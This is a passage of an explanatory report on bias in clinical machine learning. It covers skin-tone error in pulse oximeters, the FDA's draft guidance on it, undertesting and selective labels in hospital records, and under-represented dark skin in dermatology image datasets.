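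The evidence of lasting injury is weaker. Patients with an unrecognised need had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, but they were no more likely to die. A delay of about 48 minutes seems too short to explain that many readmissions, so other differences between the patients may have contributed. But the analysis included only patients who eventually had a blood test that revealed the problem, and those who never had one could have fared worse. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients but that the evidence on unequal outcomes is insufficient.

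A British hospital's records suggest how the error can affect decisions. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* covered 748 adults with COVID-19 who were moved to intensive care. Their oximeter readings at transfer were similar across ethnic groups, but median oxygen saturation in blood samples was 94.4% for White patients, 93.0% for Black and mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% for Indian and Pakistani patients. The latter groups were also breathing faster. These differences would be expected if doctors moved patients at the same oximeter reading, although the study could not show that the readings drove the decisions.

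### Measuring skin instead of recording race

Martin and colleagues ran the most detailed study to date that measured skin tone directly. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service in England had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. The participants were 903 ventilated patients in 24 intensive care units, and the team deliberately recruited more people with darker skin. It used a spectrophotometer, which measures reflected light, to calculate each patient's individual typology angle (ITA) from the lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*) of the skin:

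ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees.

Lighter skin has a higher angle. The main comparison was between a typical patient with light skin (46°) and one with dark skin (−44°).

At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for dark skin than for light skin. This small difference had a large effect near the thresholds at which patients were told to act. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% ranged across the five devices from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin, and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common for dark skin. The choice of device also mattered greatly, since the best device for dark skin missed fewer cases than the worst did for light skin.

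EquiOx, a study at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, included 1,760 paired measurements from 631 patients, 14% of whom had dark skin, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*. The oximeters were worse at detecting low oxygen in patients with darker skin (Healio, 2025). The study seems at first to contradict the 2020 findings because the oximeters often read too low, though less so in patients with darker skin, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025).

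All five devices that Martin and colleagues tested read too low at high oxygen saturations and too high at low ones, and darker skin raised the readings throughout. This increase offsets part of the error in patients with plenty of oxygen but adds to the error in patients who are short of it. A study of mostly well-oxygenated patients can therefore find that oximeters are more accurate on average in dark skin, even though they miss more cases of dangerously low oxygen.

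Some studies have found no meaningful effect of skin tone. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, which used a visual colour scale at a single centre, found differences within the device's expected error and no trend towards larger errors in darker skin. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand that found no effect, but note that it also relied on a subjective measure of skin tone.

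Manufacturers report good results too. Barker and Wilson (2022), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, tested 75 volunteers and found average errors of −0.20 percentage points in Black participants and −0.05 in White participants. Barker and Wilson both work for Masimo, which says it calibrated the device on nearly equal numbers of people with dark and light skin. Medical Economics (2025) describes a later Masimo trial, INSPIRE, which measured skin tone in patients and has so far reported similar performance across groups. These results may well be right for Masimo's sensors. Martin and colleagues tested cheap home devices and warn against applying their findings to hospital equipment. But the 75 volunteers were healthy, and poor blood flow makes the effect of skin tone worse.

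### How the error reaches a model

Many severity scores and models that predict deterioration use oxygen saturation as an input. The UK's National Early Warning Score, for example, adds points as the reading falls.

Suppose two patients both have a true saturation of 92%. The oximeter shows 94% for the one with light skin and 95% for the one with dark skin, a difference within the range that Martin and colleagues found. The English home-monitoring scheme told patients to seek medical help at 94% or below, so only the patient with light skin would have sought help.

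Now suppose the same two patients are in hospital, where software calculates the risk of deterioration as

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = −1.3 − 0.25 × (reading − 94).

The first patient's z is −1.3, which gives a risk of 21%. The second patient's z is −1.55, which gives 18%. If the software alerts a nurse at 20%, only the first patient gets a visit, although the two are equally short of oxygen.

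Training can correct some of the oximeter's error if the label does not depend on the oximeter. A model that predicts death, and has some information about skin tone, could learn that a reading of 95% signals a higher risk in a patient with dark skin. But health records usually contain race at best, rather than skin tone, and developers may leave race out. If the label comes from the oximeter, such as whether the reading falls below 90% within the next day, the training data contain nothing that would reveal the error.

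Sleep studies often use an oximeter to judge the severity of sleep apnoea (repeated interruptions of breathing during sleep), and the resulting scores can serve as training labels. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, on breathing events identified from airflow. Scoring based on oxygen detected roughly 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white participants. If the oximeter is the cause, a model trained on such scores would underestimate the severity of Black patients' apnoea, yet appear accurate when tested against the same scores.

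Few researchers have measured how the error affects a trained model. One example is *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022), which describes a model that estimates oxygen saturation from a person's breathing, using oximeter readings as the labels. The labels were higher on average for Black participants than for white ones, but the model's estimates for the two groups were closer together. This makes sense because breathing signals don't directly reveal skin colour, so the model had little basis for reproducing an error that depends on it. But the comparison used no arterial blood samples, so it doesn't show that the estimates were accurate for either group. The model would also reproduce any overestimate common to all the labels.

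### Why more patients do not remove the error

If each reading equals the true saturation plus a fixed error b and some random noise, averaging over n patients shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n but leaves b unchanged. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points and b is 1.5 points for patients with dark skin. Increasing the number of these patients from 100 to 10,000 reduces the uncertainty in the average from 0.3 points to 0.03, but the average reading is still about 1.5 points too high.

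More data help if they include a second, more accurate measurement. Arterial samples show how far off each oximeter reading was, and developers can use the paired measurements to estimate a correction. The simplest correction would subtract a fixed amount for each race. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found average overestimates of 2.60 points in Black patients, 2.47 in Asian patients and 1.71 across all patients. But no single number would work for every patient in a group, because the racial gap widened as the readings fell and people of the same recorded race have a wide range of skin tones.

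Subtracting the same amount from every reading in a group cannot restore information that the sensor lost. It leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC within that group does not change. In the 2020 Michigan data, the AUC for detecting low oxygen was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. Martin and colleagues also found that the AUC tended to fall as skin got darker. A hospital could miss fewer cases among patients with dark skin by correcting their readings downwards, but it would get more false alarms. That may still be worthwhile, since these patients currently have fewer false alarms.

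Another approach is to take one blood sample from each patient, see how far off the oximeter is, and adjust later readings by the same amount. This would avoid using race, but it works only if the error stays fairly constant. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of hospital patients in the US veterans' health system, suggests that it often doesn't. A recent close match between oximeter and blood sample gave some reassurance about later normal readings in white patients, but less in Black patients.

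Correcting readings by measured skin tone looks more promising than correcting them by race. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* describes a dataset that links measured skin tone to clinical records, which researchers could use to develop such a correction. They would also need to know which oximeter produced each reading, because the error varies so much between devices. A dataset's documentation could name the device, and the Healthsheet's questions on devices encourage this, but the name is useful only if someone has measured that device's error across skin tones.

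Fixing the sensor would help every model that uses its readings. The manufacturer Medtronic has received FDA clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Clearance alone doesn't show how much of the accuracy gap the processor removes. A better sensor also won't correct the old readings in hospital databases, which developers will go on using to train models for years.

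### The US draft guidance

This case supports the data-first argument better than the care-management score does, because the wrong readings are in the records whatever developers decide to predict. But the tests that devices had to pass are also partly to blame. The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy, the accuracy root mean square, combines its average error (bias) with the spread of its errors:

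A_RMS = √(bias² + spread²).

A device with a spread of 2.5 points and no bias has an A_RMS of 2.5. Adding a bias of 1.5 points raises it only to 2.9, so a device with that bias would also pass a limit of 3. In practice, Martin and colleagues likewise found no clear pattern in A_RMS across skin tones, even where the rates of missed low oxygen differed greatly.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed adding a direct test of the difference. Its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing each new device on at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least 3,000 paired measurements at saturations between 70% and 100%. Staff would sort the volunteers into three groups using the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten skin colours, with each group making up at least a quarter of the total. They would also measure each volunteer's ITA, including where the sensor touches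 the skin.

The draft keeps the A_RMS limit of 3% and adds limits on how much bias may differ between any two skin-tone groups. The difference should be below 1.5 percentage points when true saturation is above 85%, and below 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The same limits apply to a change of 100° in ITA. A manufacturer whose device meets them could say on the package that it performs comparably across skin tones. The instructions for all devices should warn that skin pigmentation can affect readings.

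Martin and colleagues think these limits may be too loose. A difference of 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they found in the five devices they tested, and differences of that size came with many more missed cases in people with dark skin. The proposed test also uses healthy volunteers, so a device could pass it and still perform worse in patients with poor circulation.

The recommendations would not be legally binding, and they mainly concern new products. For oximeters already on sale, the FDA recommended that manufacturers test for differences in performance across skin tones and submit the results, MedTech Dive reported. The agency also planned to publish a list of devices labelled as performing comparably across skin tones.

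Progress since then has been slow. The FDA had first warned about the problem in 2021, but its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the new oximeter guidance only as "under construction". In October 2026 the agency made finalising the guidance a second-tier priority for the following twelve months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Its 2013 guidance applies until it finishes the new version.

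## Laboratory tests and the patients who are not tested

A pulse oximeter gives a reading, right or wrong, for almost anyone who wears one, but laboratory results exist only when a clinician orders a test. Clinicians order more tests for people who seem ill. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics and found that those with life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients did. A researcher who keeps only patients with many results will therefore have an unusually sick sample.

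If clinicians test one group less readily than another, the missing results also reflect that difference. A model trained on the records may then underestimate how ill the less-tested group is.

### What a test order reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured whether a test order, regardless of the result, predicts if a patient will be alive three years later. They studied all 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of 272 common tests, having the test in the record predicted survival, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were usually more likely to die, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups, they were more likely to survive.

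The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them.

Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 91.4% of patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. The hour doesn't affect anyone's health, but doctors mostly see sick patients in the middle of the night, so a 4 am order suggests that someone was worried. Whether the patient was staying in the hospital explained only part of this pattern.

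Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models that looked at one kind of test at a time, so their results don't mean that timing would predict better than a full clinical picture. The data are also two decades old, and some blood values really do vary over the day. But the finding makes it hard to treat missing results as random noise. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), a review, gives an example of how testing patterns can mislead. Researchers saw a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients and at first attributed it to the body clock, but more frequent sampling of sicker patients later turned out to explain at least part of it.

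Developers can also train a model on which tests doctors ordered, since those orders reflect some of the experience and intuition that doctors don't write down. But the orders also reflect doctors' blind spots. If doctors worry less about one group's symptoms, they will order fewer tests for that group, and its patients will appear to be at lower risk than they are.

### Black and White patients in two emergency departments

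In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in emergency departments, where patients generally don't choose their doctors. They analyzed 336,824 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, from the public dataset MIMIC-IV (the successor to MIMIC-III), and 541,310 visits to Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor.

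A simple comparison would mislead because the White patients were about nine years older and nurses had rated their cases slightly more urgent on arrival. The researchers paired each Black patient's visit with a visit to the same hospital by a White patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and urgency score. They dropped visits without a match, leaving 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

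They compared seven tests. Four showed statistically clear differences at both hospitals:

| Test | Boston: White rate minus Black rate | Michigan: White rate minus Black rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | +1.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel (blood salts, sugar and kidney function) | +1.5 points | +1.9 points |
| Blood culture (bacteria in the blood) | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |
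| Troponin (heart damage) | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

These differences are small. Matching removed most of the original gap, which was 9.1 points for blood counts in Boston. The difference in blood cultures may matter more than its size suggests, because doctors order the test for only about one patient in ten. In Boston, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, so Black patients were about 8% less likely to have one. Common definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, require a blood culture, so a patient without one cannot count as a case.

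Doctors tested Black patients more often for troponin, so the study doesn't show that they order every test less often for Black patients. Chang and colleagues also could not tell whether White patients had too many blood counts or Black patients too few. Matching patients on medical history might have narrowed the gaps further, though a history can also reflect unequal care. The urgency score might be biased too, but leaving it out of the matching gave similar results.

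The researchers did not train a model on these data. They point out that measuring the effect on a model's accuracy in each group would require knowing the true diagnoses of the people who were not tested.

### How an untested patient becomes a healthy one

Developers usually fill the gaps in selective labels by giving untested patients a negative label, as if the test had come back clear. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe this practice in models for sepsis and for infections caught in hospital. Developers do this because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for untested patients, who are the majority.

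Suppose two hypothetical groups each have 1,000 patients, 20% of whom are ill. Doctors test 300 people in each group with a perfectly accurate test, but they test 90% of the ill people in group A and only 70% in group B, perhaps because they are less familiar with how the disease looks in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 200 |
| Ill patients whom doctors test | 180 | 140 |
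| Recorded rate of illness | 18% | 14% |
| Share ill among the 300 tested | 60% | 47% |
| Share ill among the 700 untested | 3% | 9% |

A model trained on these records will learn that group B has less disease, although the true rates are equal. Leaving out the untested patients doesn't help, because group B also has a lower disease rate among those tested (47% against 60%). Checking overall testing rates wouldn't reveal the problem either, since doctors tested 30% of each group.

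Testing would even lead developers to choose the less accurate model, because the held-back records have the same false negatives. A model that predicts 18% for group A and 14% for group B will look perfectly calibrated. One that correctly predicts 20% for both will seem to overestimate the risk by 2 points in group A and 6 points in group B.

Comparing the AUC within each group may not expose the problem either. If doctors miss ill people in group B at random, the model can still rank group B's patients correctly against each other. The harm occurs when patients from both groups compete for the same resource, because those in group B get lower scores than equally ill patients in group A.

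Chang, Sjoding and Wiens warn that this can reinforce itself. Suppose doctors start using the model to decide whom to test and, as a result, test only 60% of the ill people in group B. The next set of records will show a rate of 12%, and a model retrained on them will give group B even lower scores.

Unequal testing doesn't always lead to an unequal model. The model can learn the false difference only if it can tell the groups apart, either from race or from other information that varies with race. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would predict 16% for everyone in the example, which is too low, but equally so for both groups. Unequal testing also causes no problem if the untested patients are all healthy.

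Chang, Sjoding and Wiens simulated the effect of doctors testing one group of patients too little. The gap in AUC between the groups grew as testing fell if the undertested group had more disease, but never exceeded 0.01 if it had less, because there were fewer ill people to miss. Gaps also appeared when the same symptoms meant different things in the two groups, as they can for heart attacks in women and men. Unlike real diseases, the simulated ones were perfectly predictable from the patients' features, so the results are a better guide to when gaps arise than to how large they will be.

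### Filling in the missing answers

Without further assumptions, the records provide very little information about the health of untested patients. In group B, all 700 untested patients could be healthy or all could be ill, so the true rate of illness could be anything from 14% to 84%. Every statistical remedy narrows this range by adding an assumption or outside information.

The range is sometimes useful. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that some algorithms are worse than an available alternative whatever the missing outcomes are. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. But to identify the best achievable trade-offs exactly, they have to assume that among people with the same recorded characteristics,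 average outcomes are the same for those whose outcomes were observed and those whose outcomes were not.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, start from a similar assumption. They adapt expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses. Their method first trains one model to predict illness, using tested patients only, and another to predict each patient's chance of getting a test. It then repeats two steps:

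1. Keep the real result for each tested patient, and give each untested patient the first model's current estimate in place of a negative label.
2. Retrain the first model on these labels, with an extra penalty when its predicted risk multiplied by the chance of a test disagrees with the original record.

For one patient, the quantity that the second step tries to minimise is

L(q, p) + q × L(y, p × t),

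where L measures the error of a prediction, q is the label from the first step, p is the new predicted risk, y is the original recorded label and t is the chance of a test. Suppose two untested patients both have an estimated risk of 40%. The first resembles people whom doctors test 90% of the time, so the expected chance of a recorded positive is 36%. The second resembles people whom doctors test 20% of the time, so it is 8%. Both have a recorded label of 0, which disagrees much more with 36% than with 8%. The method therefore lowers the first patient's risk more and leaves the second's close to 40%. This offsets the tendency of ordinary training to underestimate risk in people whom doctors seldom test.

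In one simulated setting, the method reached a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients had a slightly higher AUC, 0.815, but among models with similar AUCs, the method usually left a smaller gap between groups. Chang and Wiens also tested it on 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as the truth and hid some of them to imitate biased testing. The method's AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels, though both are too low to be much use at the bedside.

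The method assumes that testing depends only on the recorded features and the patient's group. The method could help if doctors missed ill people in group B because they took certain recorded symptoms less seriously. It has no basis for correcting decisions that depended on something nobody recorded, such as how sick a patient looked. It also cannot learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

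### Information from outside the hospital

The model in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) includes a factor that doctors can see but that is missing from the records, and that raises both a patient's risk and the chance of a test. Two constraints narrow the possibilities. The first is that the overall rate of the disease is known from public health research. The second is that doctors test mostly according to risk, so at least one recorded feature affects testing only through its effect on risk. Height, for example, may affect a patient's risk of cancer, but it should not affect who gets tested among patients with the same risk.

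The model was applied to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Women of this age are not generally screened for breast cancer, so those who have a mammogram may differ a lot from those who don't. The model's risk estimates predicted cancer diagnoses, and the testing policy it inferred matched known public health policies. Adding the known cancer rate to the model made its inferences more plausible.

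In the invented example, a known rate of 20% in group B would show that 60 ill people were missing from the records, but not who they were. Often only the rate for the whole population is available, which would show that 80 cases were missing across the two groups, but not how many were missing from each. Outside data are most useful here if someone has measured the disease separately in each group, by a method that doesn't depend on who usually gets tested.

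Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, published in June, try to estimate how badly a model could perform outside the data it came from, without correcting the model. The difference between the population and the dataset can come from many causes, including income, age and insurance. Their upper bound on the model's average error in the wider population is

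average over the dataset of (w × φ × error).

The weight w corrects for causes measured in both the population and the dataset. If people on low incomes make up 30% of the population but 10% of the dataset, each of their records counts three times. The factor φ allows for the worst case when a cause, such as disability, is measured only in the dataset. Suppose a combination of features and outcome occurs in 5% of low-income patients overall, but in 8% of those with a disability. The method then multiplies the weight by 8/5, or 1.6, so each such record counts 4.8 times.

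The team tested this on data from 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American research programme, by simulating the kind of selection that occurs in hospital records. The bound was at or above the true error, within a small tolerance, in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the best alternative method. When the team compared MIMIC-IV with All of Us, the estimates were close to the real loss of accuracy for high blood pressure and diabetes, the two conditions they could check.

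A developer could use such a bound to decide that a model needs more data before a hospital relies on it. But the bound works only if the dataset includes every important cause of selection, and if every kind of person in the population has some chance of being included. It gives one figure for the whole population, so a model could pass and still do badly in a small group. The calculation also treats untested patients as healthy if the dataset labels them that way.

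### When testing reverses the prediction

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, November 2026) describes a failure worse than underestimating one group. It examines models used to detect acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by cardiac catheterisation, threading a thin tube to the heart's arteries, but only in patients they already suspect have the condition.

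The researchers took three foundation models for ECGs and trained them on catheterised patients at one hospital to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among such patients, the AUC was 0.740 to 0.770. They then used the models to score people who had received neither a catheterisation nor a stress test, and checked who had a serious cardiac event within 30 days. The AUC in this untested group was 0.381 to 0.478. A value below 0.5 means the models tended to give higher scores to people who did not have an event than to those who did.

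The reversal probably arises because some forms of the disease do not show on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 50 of them have a dangerous narrowing that the ECG cannot show. Doctors catheterise 45 of these 50 because of their symptoms or blood tests, along with 55 healthy patients, so 45% of the 100 people tested are ill. Suppose another 1,000 patients have suspicious ECGs and 30% of them are ill. Doctors catheterise nearly all of them, whatever their other symptoms, so about 30% of those tested are ill. A model trained only on the ECGs and results of catheterised patients learns that a normal ECG is more dangerous than a suspicious one. The opposite is true among the untested, where only 5 of the 900 people with normal ECGs are ill.

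The team next trained separate models to predict different forms of the disease, using ECGs from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all undergone coronary artery examinations. They then applied the models to the untested patients at the first hospital. Models for three kinds of heart attack, which more often show on an ECG, had AUCs between 0.680 and 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. A model for all forms together had an AUC of 0.517, close to guessing.

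The usual statistical correction is to weight the tested patients so that they resemble everyone else. In a simulation, this worked only when the researchers used each patient's true probability of being tested, which took into account clinical information that the model didn't have. Hospitals seldom know these probabilities. Weights based on the model's inputs didn't prevent the reversal.

The 30-day events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis. Some had nothing to do with a missed coronary problem, and doctors may have avoided catheterising very frail patients who were likely to die anyway. That could explain part of the reversal, but it is less consistent with the heart attack models' success in predicting the same outcome in the same people. Schubert and colleagues did not compare racial groups or the sexes, so their study shows a danger for untested patients in general.

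As with the care-management score, changing the label improved the model. The better labels identified forms of the disease that an ECG can reveal, and the researchers had them only because someone in Chongqing had recorded each form separately.

### Testing some patients at random

A more direct remedy is to test some of the people whom doctors would have left untested. In the invented example, a hospital could pick 100 of the 700 untested patients in each group at random. It would expect to find about 3 ill people in group A and 9 in group B. Multiplying these numbers by seven gives roughly the 20 and 60 ill people missing from the records. A sample this small would give only a rough estimate, but because the patients were picked at random, the estimate wouldn't depend on any assumption about why doctors had tested some people and not others.

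*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) applies the idea to software that predicts laboratory results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. Each skipped test leaves the hospital with one less result for checking the software. The paper proposes adding some randomness to when the software's alert appears, then giving more weight to the results that were less likely to exist. In simulations, this corrected the difference between measured and actual performance, without assuming that the records contained everything that influenced the doctors.

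Random testing is easy to justify for an extra analysis of blood already drawn, but much harder for catheterisation, which can injure the patient. For invasive tests, hospitals can instead follow untested patients and see who becomes ill, as Schubert and colleagues did. This misses illnesses that develop slowly or that another hospital treats.

### Whether everyone should get the same tests

Doctors were right not to test some of the untested patients. A test costs money, and a false alarm can lead to further procedures that do harm. Agniel and colleagues note that more than a dozen countries have campaigns to reduce unnecessary testing. If a hospital raised Black patients' rate of blood counts to match White patients', it might only be adding unnecessary tests. It could be better to lower White patients' rate, which would do no harm if the tests removed had never found anything.

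Equal testing rates are also a poor goal when groups differ in how much disease they have. If one group has twice as many cases, testing both equally will probably miss more ill people in that group. In the invented example, the rates were already equal, but the records still missed three times as many cases in group B. A better standard is that equally ill people in different groups should have the same chance of being tested.

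Hospitals cannot check this standard from their own records, because they don't know which untested people were ill. The objection therefore weakens the case for treating every difference in testing as a bias, but it doesn't justify assuming that untested patients are healthy. Developers choose to make that assumption, and a dataset's documentation could state it, along with the testing rate in each group. Readers would then know that the labels might be wrong, though finding out how many are wrong would still take new tests or later follow-up.

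## Under-represented patients: skin images and a kidney model trained on veterans

Patients whom doctors seldom test still have records, but other groups barely appear in the data at all. The usual advice is to add them, and two cases show how well that works. One is software that looks for skin cancer in photographs, trained mostly on images of light skin. The other is a model that predicts kidney injury, trained mostly on data from men.

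Training usually adjusts a model until its average error is as small as possible. If a minority makes up a share p of the records, then

average error = (1 − p) × majority's error + p × minority's error.

Suppose p is 6%, and the model is wrong about 10% of the majority and 20% of the minority. Its average error is 10.6%. Halving the minority's error would lower the average by 0.6 points, as would cutting the majority's from 10% to about 9.4%. If only one of these improvements is possible, training to lower the average error does little to favor the one that helps the minority.

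A flexible enough model can fit both groups. But it still has fewer examples from the minority, so its predictions for that group depend more on who happened to be in the sample. This problem depends more on the number of minority records than on their share of the data, and a 6% minority in a dataset of a million people is still 60,000 people.

### Which gaps more records can close

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available measurements. Bias (B), in the statistical sense, is the error of a model that is too simple to fit the real pattern. Variance (V) is the error that comes from having learned from one limited sample instead of another. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

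gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

Collecting more records of the same kind reduces variance, and using a more flexible model reduces bias, but noise falls only if someone measures something new. For example, if a blood test predicts death less well in women than in men, adding the same test results from a thousand more women will not make women's deaths easier to predict. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal errors for both unless it gets new information or predicts less well than it could.

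Developers can't observe the three parts directly, and noise is especially hard to estimate. But they can train the model on larger and larger samples and see how its error falls. For many kinds of model, the error in each group roughly follows

error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of records from that group, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited records. Suppose α is 2 and β is 0.5 for two groups. Group A has 10,000 records and a δ of 10%, so its error is 12%. Group B has 400 records and a δ of 15%, so its error is 25%. Raising group B to 10,000 records would cut its error to 17% and the gap from 13 points to 5. If both groups then grew at the same rate, the gap would stay at 5 points, the difference between their values of δ.

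The researchers found this mixture in an experiment on predicting income from census data. Increasing the number of records from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that a gap of about 4 points would remain even with unlimited records.

They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III. The model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who were 3.4% of the sample, while White patients were 70.8%. A group's share of the data was a poor guide to how accurate the model was for that group. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates despite similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%).

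More notes reduced the error in every group and narrowed some of the differences between groups. Other differences were concentrated in patients with particular diseases. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests that developers should look at what the notes leave out about cancer patients or collect more notes from them. In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised the error in both groups because each model had fewer patients to learn from.

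This method assumes the labels are correct. Random mistakes in one group's labels add to that group's noise. Systematic mistakes, such as recording untested patients as healthy, may not show up.

### Skin images

In 2022, Wen and colleagues reviewed 21 public collections of skin lesion images, containing 106,950 images in total. Only about 2% of the images came with a record of the patient's skin type. Of those, ten showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin. The exact number of dark-skinned patients in the remaining 98% is unknown, but 11 of the 14 collections that named a country came entirely from Europe, North America and Oceania.

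The data developers use to check their models can be just as narrow. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) cites a validation set in which fewer than 3% of cases had type V skin and one case had type VI, the two darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale.

To measure the consequences, Daneshjou and colleagues published a test set called Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) in 2022. It has 656 images of skin lesions, each labeled with a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis and one of three skin-tone groups, according to *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). The team deliberately included many images of the lightest and darkest skin, and tested whether existing models could tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

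The models did far worse than their developers had reported. One of them, DeepDerm, had an AUC of 0.88 on its original test images and 0.56 on the new ones. Its AUC on the new images was 0.61 for the lightest skin and 0.50, no better than guessing, for the darkest.

Dark skin and uncommon diseases both contributed to the drop from 0.88, but dark skin cannot account for most of it, because the score on light skin was also poor, at 0.61. Unfamiliar clinics or cameras are an unlikely explanation because, as the preprint *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) points out, DeepDerm's training data included images from the same sites. The sample of models was small, since most developers of dermatology software don't share it.

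Daneshjou and colleagues then retrained models on some of the DDI images, and the gap in performance between light and dark skin closed. This is the best evidence in dermatology that adding under-represented patients to the training data can close such a gap. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from adding darker skin. The new images also included uncommon diseases and diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, and the test images came from the same collection.

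The quality of the diagnoses could matter a great deal. Dermatologists, whose opinions often serve as labels for skin images, also did worse on dark skin in the DDI study. If a developer collected new photographs of dark skin and asked dermatologists to label them by eye, the data would include more patients with dark skin, but some of their labels would be wrong.

### Skin tone or the mix of diseases?

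Researchers now disagree about how much of the problem is due to skin tone. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a common disease and 60% of cases of a rare one, whatever the patient's skin colour. If 80% of the light-skinned patients and 50% of the dark-skinned patients have the common disease, and the rest have the rare one, the model detects 84% of cases on light skin and 75% on dark skin. The 9-point gap comes from the different mix of diseases, though it could be mistaken for an effect of skin tone. The developers would need more images of the rare disease to close it, because more photographs of the common disease on dark skin would not help.

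*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (September 2026) argues for this explanation. Its own measurements on DDI found a small effect of skin tone, and it notes that pooled analyses put the disparity at a few points of AUC. It also cites earlier work by Rikhye and colleagues on a company's remote dermatology system, which found that the mix of conditions drove differences in error more than demographics did.

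Skin tone can still matter, because a small average effect could hide a large one for particular diseases, and a patient with dark skin and an uncommon disease faces both problems. The data can still be at fault too, because which diseases appear in a collection also depends on who reached a clinic and what its doctors chose to photograph. But the finding changes what developers should collect, since meeting a target for the number of images of each skin tone could leave most of the loss of accuracy in place.

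Developers can now find many more images of dark skin than Wen and colleagues could in 2022. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) draws on newer collections that include one from sub-Saharan Africa, one of Indian patients, and one whose creators recruited contributors through web search advertisements. Researchers have also begun to test general-purpose AI models on photographs that patients take themselves, as in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026). Such photographs are closer to what people will upload than the pictures in a dermatology atlas. The number of dark-skin images is easier to establish than whether they have reliable diagnoses and cover the right diseases.

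### A kidney model trained on veterans

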